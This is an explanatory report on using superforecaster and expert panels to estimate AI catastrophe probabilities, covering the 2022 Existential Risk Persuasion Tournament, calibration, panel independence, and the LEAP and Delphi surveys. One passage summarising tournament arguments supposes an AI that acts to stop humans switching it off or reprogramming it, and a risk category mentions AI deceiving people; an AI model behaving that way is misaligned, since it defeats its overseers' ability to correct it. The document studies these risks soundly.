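# Superforecaster and Expert Panels as Independent Sources of AI Catastrophe Probabilities

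## Why a regulator might ask an outside panel for a probability

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject for reasoned judgements, usually probabilities, about something nobody can yet measure. Public health and environmental agencies have used it for decades. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls it one of the only options when policymakers cannot wait for conclusive evidence. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They ask a panel, a group of people who give numerical probabilities under a fixed procedure, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a catastrophe, usually defined as the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years.

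Such panels draw on domain experts in AI, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and on superforecasters, who are generalists who did best in past forecasting tournaments. In the best-known exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

### What the regulator lacks

A regulator trying to judge how dangerous a new AI model is has less information than the developer, which holds the model, the results of its own tests and the logs of incidents since release. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to publish or is legally required to hand over. The developer also has a financial interest in a low estimate, since a high one can delay a release or bring in costly safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes this problem among the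 arguments against regulating by estimated risk, because a limit on the estimate may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones.

A panel solves part of the problem because a regulator can convene one without the developer's permission. The regulator needs a budget, a list of names and a carefully drafted set of questions.

One reason a regulator might ask an outside panel for a probability is that limits on AI risk increasingly require one. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable. A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. For example, a rule might forbid a system from raising the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability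 that triggers safeguards. It serves as a proxy for risk because testers can measure an ability more easily than a probability of harm. Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone still has to judge how much risk comes with a given ability, and an outside panel is one option.

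Policy debates can also rest on probabilities that no one states. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, observes that participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. He compares this with inflation, where economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s, so a central banker who disagrees with the consensus can at least say by how much.

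Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities because people interpret them differently. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took that to mean better odds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount the episode in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, along with experiments in which people attached numbers to everyday phrases. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

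Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that elicitation is not a low-cost alternative to doing the science. A regulator who can get access to a model and test it should do so rather than rely on a panel alone.

### What "3% by 2100" means

Suppose a panellist gives a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The figure is her degree of belief, or how confident she is that this will happen. Philosophers have long used bets to define degrees of belief precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an analysis in which a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which she would as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. So for this panellist, 3 pence is the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100.

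Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The usual solution is to ask only what price a forecaster considers fair for the bet, whether or not she would ever make it. Drawing balls from a bag illustrates the same idea without a payout. If she gives a 3% probability of extinction by 2100, she is as confident of it as she would be of drawing a red ball, blind, from a bag of 3 red balls and 97 white ones.

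The date is part of the claim. If the yearly chance is a constant f, the chance over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

so 3% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 works out at about 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,400. Intuition handles this badly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, take a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People without practice may add the years up and arrive at 100%, or average them and stay at 1%.

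Most familiar risk figures come from counting past events. For example, the yearly risk that a flood kills a given person in the United States is about 1 in 8 million, based on records of past deaths. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale in question, so there are no cases to count, but that does not make the chance zero. Similarly, it would be odd to say that a coin has no probability of landing heads just because no one has tossed it. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle "the problem of the single case".

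An analyst can use a broader class of events that has a history, such as powerful new technologies, but the answer depends on the class, and choosing one is a judgement. Safety engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) points out that major accidents are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide. Engineers most need expert judgement in these cases, but they also have the most reason to doubt it.

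Some thinkers, including John Maynard Keynes, have doubted that one-off events have numerical probabilities. A regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it affects how to interpret a panel's estimates. When one panellist says 0.3% and another says 3%, they may have seen exactly the same facts, and neither has made a measurement error.

If a probability is only somebody's belief, other people need a reason to act on it. Following the rules of probability isn't reason enough, since a person can obey all of them and still believe absurd things. Forecasters offer a track record, and the basic test of a track record is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance occur, about 30% of those she gives a 30% chance, and so on. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies this test to a crowd's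 forecasts about disease. Weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* links differences in calibration to how often people get feedback on their predictions and what kind they get.

Calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) notes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on each toss of a fair coin. Tournaments therefore also reward forecasters for moving towards 0 or 1 when they have good reason to. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave Syria's president a 60% chance of staying in office would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he stayed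 and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he fell.

Both measures need many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single forecast of a 3% chance of extinction cannot be well or badly calibrated. Trust in it has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions or her knowledge of the subject, so the choice of panellists matters a great deal.

### Two kinds of panellist

Superforecasting grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In his first large project, which became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists in world politics gave probabilities for events inside and outside their own fields, mainly one, three or five years ahead. Within their own fields, they struggled to forecast more accurately than specialists from other fields, or than simple extrapolation from how often such events had happened before. Tetlock and colleagues have since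 complained that eager reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who assigned probabilities to the outcomes of more than 500 events, including the 2012 Russian presidential election. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together in elite teams.

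*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. If luck had produced their scores, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but they did not. The better forecasters in the project were good with numbers and looked for evidence against their own views. Of the habits the team measured, revising forecasts often was the best predictor of accuracy.

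A regulator might ask superforecasters because their scored forecasts show that they can turn scattered evidence into sound probabilities, and because most of them have no career that depends on AI being dangerous or harmless. Their record, however, is mostly on short-range questions. Questions in the intelligence tournaments typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and Muehlhauser puts most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts at one to six months ahead, too short to show much about forecasts of ten years or more. A question about 2100 is more than seventy years out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, grant that the early tournaments suited short-run events that anyone could verify, and that tracking those events helps only if they are in fact precursors of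 the long-run danger.

Rae and Alexander identify three possible sources of an edge in forecasting: private information, an understanding of the causes at work, and a general skill at extrapolating from past to future. Tournaments select superforecasters for the general skill, but domain experts should have the causal understanding that superforecasters lack. A civil engineer, for example, knows how strong the materials are and can work out from that whether a structure will hold. In nuclear proliferation, the example that Tetlock and colleagues use, expertise includes durable knowledge about centrifuges and enriched uranium as well as particulars such as satellite photographs of North Korean reactors. An AI specialist might know how developers train their models, which safeguards have failed before, and what capabilities a model would need to cause mass deaths.

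Causal knowledge should matter most in new situations, where past data no longer applies but a good model of the causes still might. This is the best argument for putting AI experts on a panel. Karger makes a version of it in the interview, saying that superforecasters proved themselves in ordinary times, but that if AI is changing so quickly that only people at the frontier can follow it, one may want to defer to them.

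According to Rae and Alexander, every form of expertise is weakest where relevant history is scarce and the mechanisms are poorly understood, and much of the worry about AI fits that description. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* discusses the possibility that on some topics no one knows enough to make an informed prediction. Specialists also have a professional reason to think their subject important. Tetlock and colleagues began their study expecting proliferation experts to raise false alarms about proliferation.

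The two groups' estimates could both be too high or both too low, so Karger warns against assuming that the truth must lie between them. Karger and colleagues list the right mix of generalists and specialists among the field's open problems.

When the question is about a specific model, the developer has most of the private information, and neither superforecasters nor expert panellists have it unless the developer shares it.

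### Three meanings of "independent"

Regulators want an independent estimate, and the word covers three different properties.

Independence of control means that the developer does not pay the panellists, choose them or approve what they publish. This is the ordinary sense in which an auditor is independent. A regulator can secure it by contract and by asking about shareholdings and past employment. It guards against bias from the developer's interest in the answer.

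Independence of information means that the estimate does not rely on facts the developer supplied. This protects against selective disclosure, but it often excludes the best evidence available. An outside reviewer can fully control its own conclusions and still depend on the developer for evidence, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models, did when it reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic in 2026. A panel that uses only public sources avoids this dependence but knows less about the model.

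Independence of error means that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to those in other estimates, and that panellists' mistakes are unrelated to one another's. The value of asking many people depends on this independence, because averaging cancels much of the error when some guesses are too high and others too low. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) write in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that when forecasters have all looked at the same information, it is as if there were only one of them.

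A panel can easily have the first property without the other two. Say a ministry pays ten university researchers to estimate the chance that a new model will help someone cause a catastrophe. The developer has no say in the matter, and none of the ten has ever worked for it. All ten read the developer's published safety report, since nothing else describes the model in any detail. The report relies on a test that missed a dangerous ability, so all ten estimates come out too low, as does the developer's own. The ministry now has eleven figures that roughly agree, and it may well take that as confirmation.

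A little arithmetic shows how much the ministry has lost. If n panellists all err by the same typical amount, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

panellists whose errors are unrelated. With ten panellists and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. Recruiting more people of the same background hardly helps, since at that correlation even a panel of a thousand is worth slightly less than two. The ministry would do better to spend the money on a few people who have read different things.

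## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: design, results and criticism

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered superforecasters and specialists online, asked them how likely various dangers were to kill much or all of humanity, and offered them money to persuade one another.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when he and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, they could find no systematic survey of such risks. Many people cited *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates. There were also some think-tank reports and a quick poll of people at a conference. Their definitions of an AI disaster ranged from mild annoyance to extinction, so nobody could compare their numbers. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions.

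### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 who specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This must be a mistake, because the same write-up counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The organisers gave more places to AI specialists than to climate specialists, for example, because the tournament had more questions about AI. Only about ten participants were nuclear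 specialists.

Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasts. He can see how this might have skewed both groups. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If both happened often, the tournament lost people at each extreme, and the gap between the two populations is wider than the one it measured.

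### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field grouped together, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and the explanations ran to more than five million words.

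All participants answered the questions about the risk of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The organisers' total of 172 questions seems to count each date separately.

For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecasts. They also paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

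Hadshar counts these incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but this advantage is smaller for the headline numbers. On each long-run question, participants gave their own belief and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions of others' answers earned rewards. According to Karger, the institute's report concentrates on the unrewarded answers.

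### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median forecast. For a single danger, the expert figure comes from specialists in that danger, so the AI rows show AI experts' forecasts. For "any cause", it comes from all the experts. The last two columns show the gap between the groups, first as a multiple and then in percentage points.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Multiple | Gap in points |
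|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 | about 0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

Catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humans, the usual cut-off, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The organisers asked about "any cause" as a separate question, so the other rows do not add up to that one. People sometimes quote the "any cause" figures in the bottom row as if they were about AI. Karger does so at one point in the interview, giving 6% and 1% as the AI figures.

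In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, superforecasters and experts are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as multiples, they disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about AI extinction. The multiple matters to a regulator who multiplies a disaster's probability by its cost, because the two nuclear extinction forecasts, 0.074% and 0.55%, would give results that differ by the same multiple. The gap in percentage points is more useful to a regulator who wants to keep risk below a fixed level. If that level were 5%, the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe would fall below it and the experts' 12% would exceed it. The nuclear experts' figure comes from very few people.

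The two groups gave nearly the same answer in the asteroid row, where geology and astronomy provide a record to count from. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The asteroid result rules that out, so the disagreement about AI needs some other cause.

Biological risk is harder to compare. The institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left those questions out of the main tournament and asked them once in a survey afterwards, without the four months of debate that the AI questions received. The superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe were 0.8% from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one. Their medians for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively.

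The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice that of an AI catastrophe. Yet they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, and about thirty times as likely as pathogens. They apparently believed that a nuclear war was more likely than an AI disaster to leave survivors.

The gap between the groups also depends heavily on the date, which the familiar "eight times" conceals.

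| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in a million. For extinction by 2050, the experts' estimate is 37 times higher. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of this century's extinction risk after 2050, while the experts placed a little under two-thirds of it there. A regulator deciding what to allow in the next few years therefore faces a far wider disagreement than the headline figures suggest, although people may not be able to distinguish reliably between probabilities this small.

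Medians also don't show the spread within each group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, compares common ways of combining the answers, such as the median, the mean and the geometric mean. On four extinction questions, the highest combined figure was 12 to 179 times the lowest, depending on the question. Between five and ten people per question, most of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, which is a strange answer from someone trained in probability because no evidence could change it.

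Other forecasters with good records have given higher numbers than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Forecasters could expect such a takeover without expecting mass deaths. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a 3.99% chance of AI cutting the population by more than 10%, which is much closer to the superforecasters' figure than to the AI experts'.

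### The arguments behind the numbers

Each team wrote a summary of what its members had argued, and Hadshar sorts the main points by topic. The summaries show which considerations came up, but less about how many people found each one convincing. Karger adds that the institute's staff had to condense a vast amount of text, so what readers see of the debate depends on the staff's choices.

Participants disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Those with low estimates argued that larger models would not be enough without new breakthroughs, and one team recorded the view that existing research was a dead end. The skeptics also said that enthusiasts had wrongly announced human-level AI before, and that hostile states and criminals would slow development by sabotaging server farms or poisoning training data. Those with high estimates replied that progress had repeatedly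 outrun expert predictions, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the dead-end argument has become less convincing since.

The two groups' forecasts of AI progress were closer than their risk estimates. Asked when an AI system would have a long list of advanced abilities, the experts gave a median of 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

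A second dispute was over whether AI could physically kill nearly everyone. Sceptics relied on the cut-off of 5,000 survivors. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, and argued that hunting them down would take an AI great effort for no benefit. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Sceptics also argued that armies would fight back and that AI might strengthen defences as well as attacks.

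The other side listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. In some of its scenarios, an AI would not need to hunt people down. It might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or strip oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding. The argument about remote tribes does not apply to these scenarios, since a change in the atmosphere would reach the Sahara too. But they require an AI with enormous power over the physical world, which is much of what the sceptics doubted.

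The medians give a rough idea of how much this second dispute mattered. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. A ratio of medians is imprecise, but the two results are close. Most of the eightfold gap in the extinction figures was already present in the catastrophe figures, where the uncontacted tribes are irrelevant.

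Participants also disagreed over why an AI would harm people. Some wrote that AI systems would have no ill intent, or would look for resources in space, which has far more of them. Others answered that an AI could cause harm without malice. An AI built to maximise some reward might act first to stop humans from switching it off or reprogramming it, or it might use up resources that people need to live.

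The remaining arguments were about how humans would respond. The optimists expected research on AI safety to keep growing, with help from AI, and expected governments to regulate. They thought people would see the danger of giving AI control over critical systems and refuse to do it. The pessimists thought people would hand over control because it was efficient, that safety research was falling behind, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also thought that if AI improved itself very quickly, there might be only a few chances to get its goals right.

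A survey after the tournament roughly tested how much of the gap came from different expectations about AI progress. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, supposing that AI had reached a certain point by 2070. Among those who replied, the medians without this assumption were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a ninefold gap. If cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. Under a second assumption, that world output in some year had jumped more than 15% above its previous peak, they were 1% and 3%.

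The gap between AI experts and superforecasters shrank from ninefold to threefold when both groups assumed explosive economic growth. In the tournament itself, AI experts had put the chance of such growth before 2100 at about 25%, and superforecasters at 2% or 3%. The two groups seem to have agreed fairly well about what AI systems would be able to do, but disagreed much more about how fast those abilities would transform the world. However, only 23 AI experts answered these conditional questions, and the survey didn't define "extinction", so the threefold figure could easily have been somewhat different.

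### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the two groups' forecasts together. At the first stage, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimates. The experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

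Karger puts little weight even on that change. It is statistically significant only if each forecast counts as independent, and people who had spent months reading the same team discussion were hardly independent. News about AI safety during the tournament may also have reassured the experts. Too few people forecast the short-run questions early and again later to measure a change, which Karger considers a flaw in the project. Overall, he describes persuasion as "largely a wash".

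He followed the discussions as they happened. In some exchanges, an expert would say that his forecast was based on Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. They would keep arguing without making progress. In better exchanges, one person would point out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other would revise their forecast.

The failure to converge seems odd, because learning that someone as careful as you, with the same evidence, arrived at a number eight times yours should give you a reason to move towards it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. They find it less puzzling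 if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely as the risk of being proved wrong fell. Unlike a bad forecast for 2024, one for 2100 almost certainly can't embarrass the person who made it.

The article offers two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

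The first finding can be explained equally well without bias. As Karger says in the interview, the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. Someone who sincerely expected AI progress to compound would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. This would also explain why short-run results have settled so little. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The second finding is better evidence of bias, because people who had understood their opponents' arguments should have had a fair idea of their forecasts.

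Karger wonders whether probabilities were the wrong thing to argue about, since people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still support the same policies. The organisers' surveys give this some support. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They also gave AI the largest share of $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on these risks, except that in the later survey the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AI was getting too little attention, despite their low estimates of its risk.

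### Criticisms and replies

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them concluded years ago that AI might wipe out humanity. This raises the concern that the tournament measured the movement's opinion and labelled it expert opinion.

The composition of a panel can move its median a long way. In the worst case, where every effective altruist among the experts gave a higher figure than everyone else, about 86% of the other experts would be at or below the whole group's median. The real effect is surely smaller, but anyone who commissions a panel should ask for the medians with and without people from any one movement or employer.

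Karger agrees that the recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and that the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect. Next time he would prefer to sample from a defined population, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys published computer scientists. In the tournament's defence, he notes that its experts' estimates roughly match those in earlier expert surveys. The experts also seem not to have just repeated Ord's estimates. The nuclear experts' figure for extinction was 0.55%, more than five times Ord's 0.1%, even though his covers a broader kind of disaster over a longer period.

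A commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that personality contributed to the experts' worry. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but spending four months on one is unusual for a working scientist. The experts who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter suggests recruiting a third group whose time is about as valuable, such as academics in unrelated fields. If they were also worried, the cause would more likely be the kind of person who signs up than specialist knowledge.

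**Dropout.** About 51% of the experts left before the tournament ended, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how views changed, because a group's median can move when people leave even if nobody changes their mind. He is less concerned about the final medians, since those who stayed changed their forecasts little and those who left would probably have done the same.

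The response counts partly support him. Of the 32 AI experts, 29 have a final forecast for extinction and 30 for catastrophe. Unless AI experts were far more persistent than the other participants, the final medians must include the last forecasts of people who had already stopped taking part. This protects the medians from dropout, but it also means that some of the "final" expert forecasts reflect less than the full four months of debate.

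Several participants described thin debate in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes often looked hastily written, and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another said comment threads had never changed his views the way a conversation could, and he kept wanting to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. One who stayed, despite finding it a drag at times, said he did so because he had made a commitment, believed in the project, and wanted the money.

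These recollections come from a handful of volunteers, but Karger's account is similar. He found some exchanges excellent, but others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He replies to critics that the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that one can always say people should have spent longer. A smaller follow-up in 2023, in which participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone, also produced little agreement, so shallow debate can't fully explain why participants continued to disagree.

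Karger concluded that participants' first answers hold most of the information, since they hardly changed between the first stage and the last. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute therefore decided to survey about 100 experts and skip the months of online discussion. A regulator with a small budget could reasonably do the same, but it would lose the written arguments, which are often more useful to a policymaker than the probability estimates.

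People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Critics took this as a sign that the tournament was measuring temperament. Karger replies that the risks may be connected. If AI makes it easier to build a pathogen or start a war, someone worried about AI should worry about those too. He adds that some people may have good reasons to think the world is fragile. He concedes that the data cannot distinguish these explanations from plain optimism and pessimism.

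### The 2025 journal version

The institute first published its findings as a working paper of about 750 pages. In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of working papers, released two reviews of it, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published an 18-page version in 2025.

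In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues report the same main results as the institute's original announcement, but they put much more emphasis on explaining the stalemate, which the announcement had simply reported. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

The Unjournal later used an AI model to check which of its reviewers' suggestions had made it into the article, and notes that the model may have made mistakes. Some changes seemed to reflect the reviews, but the authors had not taken up several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference.

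Even the 95% confidence intervals that the working paper did include for its medians are easy to misread. They describe where the median would probably fall if the organisers had recruited a different set of similar people. For extinction from any cause, the top of each interval was only two to five times the bottom, but this does not show that the superforecasters were fairly sure of their 1%. The interval would be narrow even if every one of them were deeply unsure, provided that enough of them gave roughly the same number.

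## Defining the event the panel is asked about

Estimates of AI risk still measure different things under the same name, as they did before the 2022 tournament. Two large panels reported in 2026. One put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years, and the other put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. Much of the difference comes from what the organisers asked.

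The person who writes a panel's question about AI catastrophe decides how bad the event must be, what part AI must play in it, when it must happen by, what panellists should assume about the world in the meantime, and who will decide whether it has happened.

### The two panels

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, which the institute plans to continue until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts at launch were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

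The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results of the ninth survey, or wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, on the usual definition of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

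The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this event, although superforecasters also took part in the wave. The superforecasters' medians would help show whether the 2022 gap between the two groups persists, and a regulator who wants to use the panel should ask the institute for them.

The other panel used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The specialists considered 24 kinds of risk, but each person judged the severity only of those they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels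 of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

The highest figure was for "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons and breaking into computers. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from this source was 21.5%.

### Severity

LEAP sets the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly 800 million deaths. The Delphi study sets it at one million deaths, and also counts financial losses above $100 billion or damage that can't be measured in lives or money, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

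The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than the million-death threshold. Treating the two as equally bad values each life at $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries usually assume when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Ordinary crime already causes losses approaching this scale. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Those figures include crimes that do not involve AI, but they suggest that an expert could expect a $100 billion loss without imagining anything like a mass-casualty disaster.

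When Saeri and colleagues tested the survey, their financial threshold was $10 billion. Some of the risks already do more damage than that every year, so they raised it to $100 billion. They left the next level down, "severe", ending at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to put it in. They also acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to quantify. The published percentage does not separate the experts who were thinking of deaths from those thinking of financial losses.

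Press coverage of the result left out the financial route. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported odds of one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm, with deaths possibly in the millions. A minister who read only that would wrongly think the experts had put a 20% probability on millions of deaths.

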